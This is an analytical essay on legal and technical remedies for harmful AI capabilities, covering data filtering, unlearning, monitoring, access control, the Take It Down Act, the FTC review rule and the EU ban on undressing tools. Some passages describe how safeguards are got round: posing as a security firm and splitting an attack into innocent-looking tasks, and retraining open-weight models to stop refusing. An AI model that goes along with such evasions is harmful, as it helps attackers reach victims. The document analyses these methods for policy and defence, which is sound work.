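The filtered models did no better than chance on a version of the biology test that hid the answer options. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension. The filtered models still lacked the filtered knowledge after the researchers retrained them on ordinary encyclopedia articles, as a business might to adapt a model to its own work. The same harmless retraining quickly undid the safeguards the researchers had added to other models after training.

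*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports more modest results from Anthropic, which removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on questions about these weapons fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing gives 25 per cent, so the model lost a third of its advantage over guessing. Its performance in science, mathematics, code and prose did not fall significantly. But the unfiltered model knew so little about these weapons that the experiment could not show much, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether retraining would restore the lost accuracy.

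They also found that hazardous text is hard to recognise. Their most accurate classifier scored 0.96 out of 1 on sample documents written by an AI model. But when they added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data.

A filter that deletes whole documents from training data also discards harmless text and misses hazardous sentences in otherwise ordinary pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. Their models were too small for a meaningful test of dangerous knowledge, so they tried to remove medicine and keep biology. The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. One filtered model answered a health question by stating that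 "bone cysts are a type of bacteria". An unfiltered model needed only one seven-thousandth of the computing to predict medical text as well as the token-filtered model, compared with about one-thirtieth to match a model trained with whole documents deleted. Filtering tokens slightly weakened the model in biology but not in more distant subjects.

A developer can combine filtering with refusal training, although critics of filtering had worried that a model must understand a subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions. The model that had never seen medical tokens refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it did not become noticeably more likely to refuse other questions.

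The main drawback of filtering for a court is that a developer that has already trained a model has to train a new one on the filtered text. An order to filter is therefore close to an order to delete the model and rebuild it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes filtering as an effective way to limit hazardous knowledge, but warns that experiments with it are expensive, prone to error and slow to give results.

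### Knowledge in removable parts

Developers can also let a model learn hazardous material but confine it to a part they can delete. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced this method, and Shilov, Cloud and colleagues improved it in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), written for Anthropic's fellowship programme. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer for biology. On biology articles, they updated only the reserved weights. On some other articles, they switched the reserved part off so that the rest of the model learned to work without it. After training, they deleted the reserved part by setting its weights to zero.

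At any given level of general knowledge, the model lost more knowledge of biology than it would have with filtering. But it needed 5 to 6 per cent more computing than an ordinary model to reach the same general performance.

The method is also less affected by labelling mistakes. In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on stories in Spanish and English. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, and the model learned only as much Spanish from them as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000. Their explanation is that once the reserved part has specialised in Spanish, new Spanish text mainly changes that part, even without a label.

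In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to several subjects at once. They gave a model with 800 million parameters separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Each module can be turned on or off, so a single training run produces 16 versions of the model. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data, with almost no loss of general performance. In further tests, the method continued to work about as well as filtering in models with up to 5 billion parameters.

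When the researchers labelled only half of the training text, the modules did better than filtering. Without its modules, the model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model that had received 60 per cent of the training. The filtered model did as well as one that had received 85 per cent. These scores partly reflect grammar and common words, which a model can learn from any text, rather than knowledge of the removed subjects.

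Modules would suit a regulator that wants to keep virology from the public but not from vaccine researchers. But the regulator would have to name the subject before training, because a module collects knowledge only while the model is learning. Shilov and colleagues mention a different method that moves unwanted knowledge into neurons added to a finished model. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that the company has not used modules in any of its Claude models and may never do so.

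### How much retraining restores an ability

Retraining a model on the missing material is a good way to test whether an ability was removed, because a model recovers a hidden ability much faster than it learns a new one. The table shows how much retraining models needed to match an unaltered model.

| Study | Method | Retraining that restored the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | Unlearning (RMU) | 13 million tokens |
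| Shilov and colleagues | Data filtering | 85 to 92 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues | Removable part | 92 million tokens |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Data filtering | Up to 305 million tokens |

The first three rows come from the same experiment, so they are directly comparable. O'Brien and colleagues used a much larger model and different text. Rathi and Radford found a similar pattern. In their work, an unlearned model needed one-thirteenth as many tokens to recover as a model that had never seen the medical tokens.

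Even the best figures are small in absolute terms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would now take less than $100 of computing. The paper also reports an experiment on models that predict the properties of proteins. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the larger models worse at predicting how mutations affect such proteins, but hardly changed their results for other proteins. Most of the loss was in a single family of viruses. Retraining on the omitted proteins restored the lost performance, and cost $47 to $79 for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters.

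O'Brien and colleagues argue that reversing the filtering takes not only computing power but also good text on the subject and the expertise to choose it. They point out that the WMDP material cost over $200,000 to create and is fairly harmless, so a dangerous collection might be much harder to assemble. This argument is weaker for proteins, whose sequences researchers share in public databases, and for governments or well-funded groups. Filtering will stop people who would have asked a chatbot out of curiosity or anger, but probably not a competent team with the right data.

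### Why related abilities are hard to separate

A filter works best when a small set of documents contains precise facts that appear nowhere else. Many harmful abilities don't fit that description because, according to *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), hazardous and benign knowledge in the same field share vocabulary, concepts and causal explanations. As a result, a model's early stages process a defender's question and an attacker's question in much the same way, and the difference appears mostly in later stages, according to *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026). Changes to the shared stages can therefore damage the defender's answer too.

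Computer security is the hardest case, because a person who repairs a flaw in a program has to understand how someone could exploit it. Li and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that unlearning such knowledge might harm defenders as much as attackers, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists separating offensive from defensive skills as an open question. It also raises the question of whether a dangerous ability could emerge from training data that a filter has correctly classified as harmless.

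Developers can make a filter stricter, but then it removes more lawful knowledge. Shilov and colleagues tried one filter that removed only biology articles and another that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The second removed more biology, but the model then knew less about the other three subjects. The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* shows the same trade-off. Shilov and colleagues note that when the classifier caught 98 per cent of the hazardous documents, fewer than half of those it flagged were hazardous.

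Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on tendencies. In earlier studies, removing abusive text sometimes made models easier to provoke into abuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory technique, but can be rude or deceptive without having trained on any particular document. If they are right, filtering would not have helped with Rytr's review generator, because a fake review uses the same words as an honest one and differs only in whether the writer has used the product.

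An image editor falls somewhere in between. To undress someone in a photograph, it has to draw a realistic body and keep the face recognisable. A developer could remove nude pictures from the training data, as OpenAI did for DALL-E 2, and this would probably make the fakes less convincing. It would also make the model worse at life drawing and medical illustration. Almost any portrait edit has to keep the face recognisable, so removing that ability would ruin the product.

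The same methods could also hide information that people have a right to. *Position* (2026), a paper on the political misuse of safety techniques, warns that filtering lets whoever controls the training data suppress chosen subjects. Users may not notice, because the model appears not to know about the subject, whereas if it refused to answer, they would know that someone had set a limit.

### Material the model never learned

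A model can use information in a request even if its training data lacked that information. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. Their models trained on filtered data did badly from memory but well when they received the relevant summary with each question. A model with a search tool could find such text itself. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of hazardous text prevented many of these answers, but no combination of safeguards that the researchers tested withstood every attack.

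The practical danger depends on how much the model adds. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a document already contains the answer, a person with the same search tool can read it without AI. The model matters more when it explains a difficult text to a beginner or combines several sources. Filtering facts out of the training data does not remove these general skills, which are a large part of why people use language models.

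This weakness can be useful when a company runs the model on its own computers. The company can train the model without the hazardous facts and supply them to approved users from a separate database. A court could then order the company to close the database to the public, which is far easier to carry out and check than changing the model's weights.

### Copies outside the developer's control

Refusal training and filters can work reasonably well when every request passes through the developer's computers, because the developer can see misuse and repair a filter the same day. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* explains that suppressing a capability this way has a realistic chance of working only under these conditions. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filters and retrain it to stop refusing, and the developer will not know.

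A later order cannot affect those copies, so a capability restriction has to take effect before publication. Developers could delete the hazardous modules first, as Roland and colleagues suggest, or filter the training data. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data for the open-weight model it released in 2025.

Filtering makes such a model safer, but not permanently safe. Kyle O'Brien, who led the work on *Deep Ignorance*, worries that companies now treat filtering as a complete solution. O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work for a time but stop working as models improve, and thinks new science is needed rather than more of the known techniques.

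### What the law asks for

Bogen and colleagues distinguish between the training data, the model, its outputs and what people do with those outputs, and show that successful removal at one stage does not guarantee success at the next. A company therefore cannot remove something from a model the way it would find and destroy a record, though legal orders are often written as if it could.

- Removing data may not prevent an output. One image generator had trained on no copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it could still draw him because he appeared in people's personal photographs.
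- Preventing an output may leave the data in place. A filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognise Spiderman, so the company must keep information about him somewhere in its system.
- Controlling outputs does not control their use. A truthful, harmless paragraph can become part of a fraud after it leaves the model.

An order should therefore state which of these it is meant to achieve. If a company trained on a person's medical records without permission, an output filter is not an adequate remedy, because the complaint is about the data. If a chatbot reveals someone's address, the complaint is about an output, and retraining the model without the page that contained the address might not solve the problem, because the model could still find the address with a search tool.

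Bogen and colleagues doubt that unlearning will ever deliver full legal compliance, and want courts and lawmakers to hold companies to a standard of reasonable best efforts. Legislators can make that standard more specific by naming safeguards they will accept, as the European Union has done for undressing tools. *Forget Me Not?*, by Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, proposes that American regulators match the remedy to the severity of the harm, with unlearning as a milder option than deleting a model. Unlearning is a sensible remedy for a chatbot that occasionally repeats a private detail, because even an imperfect fix prevents most of the damage. It is much less suitable for weapons knowledge, which could be disastrous if recovered even once.

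### Testing for an absent ability

An inspector who obtains a forbidden output has proved that the model has the ability to produce it. A failed attempt proves much less, because someone else might succeed by rewording the request, giving the model additional material, or altering the model. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks set only a lower limit on what a determined person could get out of their models.

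A test score can overstate or understate what a model knows. On the original biology questions, a model could score 46 per cent by always choosing the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. The unlearned models scored low, but their knowledge later returned. A high score also does not prove that a model is dangerous, because, as Li and colleagues note, the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

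A developer can also prepare for a public test. O'Brien and colleagues built their word list from documents in the same benchmark as their test questions. This is reasonable in research, but a company under an order could use the same approach to remove only what the inspector will ask about. An authority should keep some of its questions secret and change them from time to time.

A short retraining test is more informative than questions alone. Roland and colleagues retrained each of their models on about half a million tokens of the removed subject. The model that had gone through unlearning recovered most of its ability, while the filtered models and those without the module did not. An inspector could use such a test to expose an ability that a company had hidden rather than removed. Passing it would show that the ability does not return after that amount of retraining, but longer retraining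 might still restore it.

Inspectors also need an unfiltered model to compare with the filtered one. O'Brien and Maiwald and their colleagues trained filtered and unfiltered models of the same size, so they could measure what filtering had removed. Companies rarely have an unfiltered version of a commercial model. Maiwald and colleagues mention Evo 2, a biological model whose developers left the genomes of many viruses out of its training data. Other researchers improved some of its abilities by retraining it on that material, but nobody knows how well it would have performed without the filtering.

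Developers hold much of the evidence. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about their training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that the documents companies publish with their models often omit how much data the companies filtered. An authority that orders filtering should therefore demand the filter, its error rates, samples of what it removed and kept, and access to the weights for retraining tests.

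An authority should avoid ordering a company to make a model "incapable" of something, because no test can prove compliance. The order could instead require that the model score close to chance on a confidential test, before and after a stated amount of retraining. A company can plan for that standard, and a court can decide whether the company has met it. The authority would still need the power to revise the test when someone finds an easier way to restore the ability.

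## Punishing misuse and controlling who has access

Developers often cannot remove an ability from a model or prove that it is gone, so governments also rely on punishing the people who misuse it. AI companies can watch for misuse, close accounts, or offer a powerful model only to people they have chosen. These remedies interfere less with lawful users than a ban does, but they depend on information about the user that is often hard to get.

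### From a forbidden act to a penalty

A conduct restriction works in stages. A legislature defines the forbidden act, and someone has to notice when it happens. Investigators then identify the person responsible, and prosecutors prove what that person did and usually what they knew or intended. A court imposes a penalty, which is supposed to deter others.

The case of James Strahler, an Ohio man who harassed women with fake sexual images, shows how much harm a person can do with AI before being punished. According to the Justice Department, he had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based AI models on his phone. Court Watch's *The Rabbit Hole* reports that he sent AI-generated harassment to at least six women. He also posed as a sympathetic friend to one victim, who confided in him without knowing he was her harasser. He texted her that he would take the harassment in her place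 if he could.

Deciding which acts to outlaw can be difficult. A legislature that wants to stop fake nude pictures can forbid people to make, keep or publish them. If it forbids only publication, a man who makes a fake nude of a colleague and keeps it on his laptop commits no offence. If it also forbids making them, the police have to find out what people do in private, and the colleague may never learn that the picture exists and so cannot complain.

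Offenders can hide behind false names, and the records that would identify them may belong to a foreign company that ignores American courts. Even an identified offender may live in a country that will not extradite them. AI can make intent harder or easier to prove. A user can argue that the model produced something worse than they requested, but if the company stored the request, prosecutors may have written evidence of the user's purpose.

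Cases are lost at each stage between offence and conviction, and the losses compound. Suppose victims report half of all offences, the police identify the offender in a fifth of those reports, prosecutors bring charges in half of those cases, and they win four out of five. Then only 4 per cent of offences end in a conviction. Identifying twice as many offenders would double that figure, but doubling the maximum sentence would not change it. If AI made offences ten times as common and the authorities could handle no more cases than before, the figure would fall to 0.4 per cent. Experts quoted in Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) warn that such cases are becoming harder to prosecute.

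### The Take It Down Act

Strahler was probably the first person convicted under the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* of the U.S. Congress (2025), which has two parts. One makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, and the other makes online platforms remove them. To convict someone over a fake image of an adult, prosecutors have to prove that:

- the defendant knowingly published it through an online service;
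- it is an intimate image of an identifiable person that a reasonable viewer could not tell from a real one;
- that person did not consent to its publication;
- that person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting;
- it is not a matter of public concern; and
- the defendant intended to cause harm, or the publication did cause harm, which can be psychological, financial or reputational.

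Agreeing to have an image made does not count as agreeing to its publication. Unlawful publication carries up to two years in prison, or three if the image shows a minor. In cases involving minors, prosecutors do not have to prove harm, but they must show that the defendant meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually. Threatening to publish a fake is also a crime if the purpose is to frighten or extort. The law exempts doctors, police officers and people who report abuse in good faith.

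The definition is narrow enough to exclude most lawful uses of an image editor, but it also leaves gaps. The Act does not make it an offence to create a fake nude of an adult or to offer a tool that does so. An obvious cartoon falls outside the definition because nobody would mistake it for a photograph.

A judge sentenced Strahler to 15 years in prison in September 2026. His devices held over 3,000 abuse images, some real and some made with AI, according to 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. The length of the sentence is weak evidence of how severe the new law is, since he had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. In May, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged two more men. According to the complaint described in Fortune's *They created AI nudes that got millions of views online* (2026), one had published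 at least 240 albums of AI-generated pornography featuring politicians, musicians and singers, and the other's material included private women and recent high school graduates.

Authorities have also seized websites. The Justice Department did so in June (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026). In September, the Manhattan district attorney seized 12 sites with sexual images of 1,200 people (Cole, *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*, 2026). Seizing a site takes down many images at once without putting each uploader on trial, though an operator who remains free can start another site.

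The people charged in these cases published on a large scale or harassed several victims. That is a sensible use of scarce investigators, but someone who posts one fake of a former girlfriend has little reason to fear prosecution. There have also been very few prosecutions compared with the 3 million sexualised images that, by one estimate, Grok produced in eleven days. Many of those images only put people in swimwear, which the Act may not cover, and many users may not have known the law. But if even one in a thousand was a crime, prosecutors would have had 3,000 cases.

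The removal duty does not require anyone to identify the offender. A victim sends the platform a signed request that identifies the image, gives contact details and states in good faith that the image was published without consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to remove any identical copies it knows of. The duty applies to sites and apps that serve the public and primarily provide "a forum for user-generated content", a definition quoted by the law firm Nelson Mullins (2025).

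Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process. The FTC enforces the duty, and Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) puts the civil penalty at $53,088 per violation. The agency opened a complaints website (FTC, 2026), and in September its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) was still explaining to victims how to use it. The FTC therefore relies largely on victims to notice when a platform misses the deadline.

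In May the FTC also sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer undressing tools. The *TIDA Nudify Warning Letter Template* accuses them of failing to give people a way to request the removal of images, not of breaking the law by offering the tools. Under this Act, such a company could add a working removal form and keep offering its tool. A conduct restriction can therefore leave a capability available even when the tool has almost no lawful use.

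The removal duty is much less precise than the criminal offence, because a platform must decide within two days and without a judge's ruling. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, calls the law "a weapon of mass censorship". The incentives support at least a milder version of this criticism. A platform risks a large penalty if it wrongly keeps an image, but the Act protects it if it removes a lawful image in good faith because the image appeared to be unlawful. A politician could ask for the removal of an embarrassing but lawful news photograph, and a cautious platform might agree. The request has to be signed, which should deter some abusers, but a platform with thousands of requests will rarely investigate each one.

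### The rule on fake reviews

The FTC's rule on consumer reviews, in force since 21 October 2024, deals with an easier problem, because a fake review usually benefits a business that customers can find. The rule's text, attached to the FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025), forbids a business to write, create or sell a review that misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product or what they experienced. It also forbids a business to buy a review of its own products that it knew or should have known was false in one of these ways.

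The difference in wording affects what the FTC has to prove. A business that writes a fake review can hardly claim ignorance, so the rule does not require separate proof of knowledge. A business that buys reviews might have been deceived by the seller, but under the "should have known" standard it cannot escape liability by asking no questions. For example, a shop that pays for 500 reviews from people who never received its product has little excuse for not knowing they are fake.

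Other terms cover paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, employees who hide their connection to the company, groundless legal threats against critics, and fake followers. Websites that only host reviews and businesses that only invite all their customers to post one are exempt from liability for buying or spreading false reviews.

When it announced the rule, the FTC gave AI-generated reviews as an example of reviews by people who do not exist. But the rule applies whether an employee invents a satisfied customer by hand or with a chatbot. It also defines a consumer review as something published on a site that displays reviews, so a draft that nobody posts is not a review. The rule therefore leaves honest users of a writing assistant alone, but it is unclear whether it could be used against a company like Rytr, which supplied drafts and left its subscribers to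 post them.

Enforcement began slowly. By December 2025 the FTC had alleged a breach in only one case, against Growth Cave, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). That case was mainly about false claims of what customers could earn, and the FTC announced that the settlement banned the defendants from selling business opportunities and credit repair programmes. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) describes spring 2026 as the real start of enforcement, with two cases in two months.

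The first was against TruHeight, which sold supplements that supposedly made children taller. The FTC alleged that the company's website had carried several thousand five-star reviews by employees posing as customers, and that bots with fake profiles had posted comments on its social media pages. The final order forbids the company and its two owners from misrepresenting reviews or paying for favourable ones. It also imposes a $4 million judgment, but the FTC will suspend part of this once they have paid $750,000, because they cannot afford the rest.

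In May 2026 the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, a Chicago company, on behalf of the FTC and the state's consumers. The company had allegedly invented local repair businesses and posted five-star reviews of them to drown out one-star reviews from real customers. Olshan's *DOJ and Illinois AG Target Alleged “Fake Local” Lead Generation Scheme* puts the number of invented business profiles at more than 15,000. According to the complaint, the scheme dates back to at least 2018.

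The largest recent settlement involving reviews is with the fashion retailer Shein, which agreed in November 2026 to pay $100 million. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*, reports that the case also covered delivery times and the origin of cotton, so it is unknown how much of the sum was for reviews. The order forbids Shein to suppress negative reviews.

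The TruHeight and Shein settlements differ mainly in how much each company could pay. The maximum penalty under the review rule is $53,088 per violation, so a seller who posted 1,000 fake reviews could owe about $53 million if a court counted each one separately. The threat of such a penalty should worry a large retailer, but it matters much less to a small company whose owners have already spent the money, and an anonymous seller abroad may ignore it.

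The two laws have different weak points:

| Stage | Take It Down Act | Fake-review rule |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Covers publishing an image, but not making one | Covers published reviews, but probably not unused drafts |
| Detection | Victims often have to find the image themselves | Buyers cannot easily tell that a review is false |
| Identification | The publisher may be anonymous | The business that benefits is usually known |
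| Knowledge or intent | Prosecutors must prove knowing publication | A buyer is liable if it should have known |
| Penalty | Prison for individuals and fines for platforms | Fines that some sellers cannot pay |

### Enforcement by AI companies

An AI company that runs a model on its own computers can act before any of this begins. When customers open an account, they accept a usage policy that forbids certain purposes. Software then scans requests and answers for signs of misuse, employees may examine what it flags, and the company can warn the user, close the account or tell the police. The company can see private use that a victim would never discover. According to Techdirt, X's own reports alerted the authorities to some of the people arrested for making child sexual abuse material with Grok.

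Companies have published some of the misuse they find. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025), OpenAI stated that since February 2024 it had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its policies. Anthropic's August 2025 threat report described a criminal who had used the company's programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, some above $500,000.

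In November 2025 Anthropic reported a more serious case, in which hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The hackers had split the attack into small, harmless-looking tasks and pretended to be a security firm testing its clients' defences. Anthropic noticed the activity, investigated for ten days and closed the accounts, but by then the hackers had broken into a few of the organisations.

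Closing an account also does not stop someone from opening another. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges. Each account averaged roughly 670 exchanges, no more than a busy programmer might need. Anthropic could see the scale of the operation only by linking the accounts.

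These reports show that monitoring catches some serious offenders, but not what share it catches, because a company can count only the misuse it notices. If a company closes twice as many accounts as it did the year before, misuse may have doubled or its detection software may have improved. Companies also choose which cases to describe, and they have a commercial reason to publish those in which their monitoring worked.

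Each company sees only the activity on its own service. Strahler had so many AI tools on his phone that any one provider might have seen only a few of his requests. Nobody monitors an open-weight model on a private computer. A company may also be unable to tell from the text alone what a user intends, since a request to find a weakness in a program looks the same whether the user owns the program or wants to attack it.

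Monitoring reduces lawful users' privacy because it works only if the company can examine what they write, including questions about illnesses, debts and divorces. When abuse is rare, most of the conversations flagged for review can be innocent. Suppose one in 10,000 conversations is abusive, and the software catches 90 per cent of those while wrongly flagging one in 1,000 of the others. In 10 million conversations, it would flag 900 abusive ones and about 10,000 innocent ones, so employees who read everything it flagged would mostly be reading innocent people's private conversations. A company can reduce this intrusion by examining only accounts with repeated flags, but it will then miss people who misuse the model once.

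A company may close an innocent person's account with much less evidence than a court would need to fine them. Losing the account can be serious for someone who uses the service at work. A usage policy works faster than a criminal law partly because it gives the accused fewer protections, so companies ought to offer an appeal that a person reads.

### Choosing who may use a model

Access control keeps a capability available but limits in advance who can use it. Medicine has long restricted some devices to licensed practitioners. In AI, companies have tried this approach mainly for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need the same skills.

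In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered unusually good at hacking. They received access under a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, but with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, checks the identity of people who want to use its models for security work.

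| Arrangement | Who gets the full ability | Who is likely to be shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Organisations that Anthropic selected | Other companies, independent researchers and the general public |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anyone, except for requests that the safeguards divert | Defenders whose requests resemble an attacker's |
| OpenAI's verified access | People and organisations that pass its checks | Those who cannot or will not prove who they are |

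Giving access to only a short list of organisations makes supervision easy and limits misuse, but it shuts out nearly everyone with a lawful purpose. A hospital or a small town may need help with its security more than a large technology company with hundreds of specialists. When a software company on the list repairs its product, all of its customers get the repair, which is a good reason to begin with the makers of widely used software. These repairs do not help an organisation whose weaknesses are in programs it wrote itself.

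Even when only a few organisations have access, an outsider could get in through a dishonest employee or a stolen password. If each of 50 organisations had an independent 1 per cent chance per year of letting an outsider use its access, the chance of at least one doing so in a year would be about 40 per cent. Adding organisations spreads the benefit more widely but increases this risk.

Sending requests to a weaker model is a gentler remedy than refusing them. A student who asks how a famous computer virus worked still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one, so a mistake by the safeguards does less harm. But the safeguards have to judge the request rather than the person, and can make the same mistakes as other filters. They may deny a professional defender the strong model when it would be most useful, and may fail to stop an attacker who divides the work into innocent-looking steps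 from using it.

A company that verifies its users' identities can let an established security firm make requests that it would block from an anonymous account. Verification also makes later punishment more realistic, because investigators have a name if something goes wrong. But a passport doesn't show what someone intends to do. Verification may also exclude honest researchers who live in an unsupported country, or who work anonymously because their government persecutes them.

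In each of these programmes, the company chooses the users. When a regulator restricts a medical device to licensed practitioners, the public can read the rule and challenge it in court. An AI company can apply unpublished criteria, favour its business partners or turn someone away without giving a reason. A bank left out of Project Glasswing had to defend itself without a tool that a competing bank might have had. The need for speed was a good reason to let Anthropic choose in April 2026, because no public authority had a licensing system ready for such a model. If restricted releases become routine, published criteria and an independent appeal would remove much of the unfairness without putting the model on general sale.

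### How long a restriction lasts

A company can restrict only its own model, so the restriction loses most of its value when a competitor offers the same ability to everyone. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. If progress had followed the trend, Anthropic could have expected other leading models to reach the same level around November 2026, counting from April.

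Anthropic itself ended the strictest stage much sooner, making Fable 5 generally available only about two months after the restricted release of Mythos Preview. Because some requests were diverted, the restriction on dangerous uses outlasted the restriction on access to the model, which is a sensible order for relaxing them. The company can keep restricting dangerous uses for as long as it runs the model, but attackers will have less reason to evade the restriction once they can get the same capabilities elsewhere. If someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model, nobody will be able to control who uses it.

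The head start protects only the systems that defenders repair before it ends. After someone finds a flaw, the software's maker has to write a fix and customers have to install it. Attackers can compare the old and new versions to work out what the maker fixed, then attack customers who have not updated. A few months may be enough for a web browser that updates itself, but far too short for the control system of a power station that engineers can shut down only once a year.

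A delay achieves less against other kinds of misuse, such as making fake nude pictures of people. It gives programmers time to repair software before attackers get a better tool, but it doesn't give people a way to prevent such pictures of themselves. Restricting an undressing tool to selected users would also make little sense, since hardly anyone has a lawful need for it.

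## Bans on AI systems that make sexual images without consent

Several governments have decided that undressing tools have so little lawful use that nobody should offer one. Such a ban is hard to write because an ordinary image editor can often make the same pictures. Under the European Union's ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, a company may not offer a tool meant for undressing people without their consent, but it may offer a general image editor with adequate safeguards. A business that uses either product breaks the law only if its purpose is to make the forbidden images.

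### From Grok to a European ban

Undressing websites had caused scandals for years, but none drew as much public attention as Grok, according to *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026). X's users could edit pictures where people had posted them, without having to look for a disreputable website. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate's estimate works out at about 190 sexualised images a minute, including one that appeared to show a child every 41 seconds.

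The subscriber limit and technical blocks that the companies introduced in January did not end the misuse. *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026) reported in June that Grok was still generating sexualised fakes of famous women.

The Dutch court order was one official response. Another came from Britain, where the technology secretary announced on 12 January that creating or requesting such images would become a priority offence under the Online Safety Act, according to the ministers' *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026). Platforms have stricter duties for priority offences than for other illegal content.

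Existing EU law mostly dealt with images after someone had made them. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) pointed out in *Addition to the AI Act*, a paper for AlgorithmWatch, that the Digital Services Act covers how platforms spread these images, while criminal law varies widely between member states. Members of the European Parliament therefore proposed adding undressing tools to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists the AI practices the EU bans outright. They did this through a bill already under discussion, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Union, 2026), which became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, and companies had until 2 December to adapt their systems.

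### Which images the ban covers

The first new prohibition concerns realistic images, video or audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts, or depict the person in sexually explicit activity, without their consent. The person must have explicitly agreed to have that particular material generated or altered. Someone who posts a holiday photograph, or even a nude one, has not agreed to let others make a sexual video from it.

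The European Union explains the limits in the preamble's numbered paragraphs, called recitals. Recital 12 defines intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area and anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. An image is realistic if it shows the person's face, voice or body believably, even if the setting is absurd. A photorealistic nude image of a prime minister riding a dragon would therefore count, but a cartoon of the same scene would not.

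The ban also does not cover nude pictures of invented adults or edits that do not make an existing picture more revealing. A photographer may use AI to brighten a nude portrait or change its background. Clothes shops may let customers try on underwear virtually, and hospitals may simulate a patient's anatomy, if the images do not expose intimate parts or if the patient consents. Doctors may also use such a system to diagnose or treat a patient who cannot consent, for instance in an emergency.

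These limits exclude many of the pictures that made Grok notorious. The ban does not cover a realistic picture that puts a colleague in a bikini if it reveals no intimate part and shows no sexual act. For the same reason, it probably does not cover the fake pictures Soares describes of the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, in lingerie. Pictures of people in very small bikinis are harder to classify, because it is unclear how much of the buttocks a picture has to show before they are "exposed".

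The second prohibition covers systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material. It applies regardless of consent, even if the material is entirely synthetic. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), by INHOPE, a network of hotlines for reporting such material, notes that AI tools can produce it without starting from a picture of a real child. The police may generate it for an investigation where national law allows, and testers may do so to check whether a system complies.

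### Two routes to a provider's liability

Under recital 12, the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities of AI systems". A provider therefore becomes liable only when it puts a system on the market or into service, and then only in one of two ways.

The first route applies if the system's intended purpose is to make the forbidden material. The second applies to systems with other purposes, and an authority has to establish three things:

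- The system's design, training, abilities or interface make the forbidden output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible.
- A user can get that output without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent the output reliably and to correct misuse that the provider observes or that others report.

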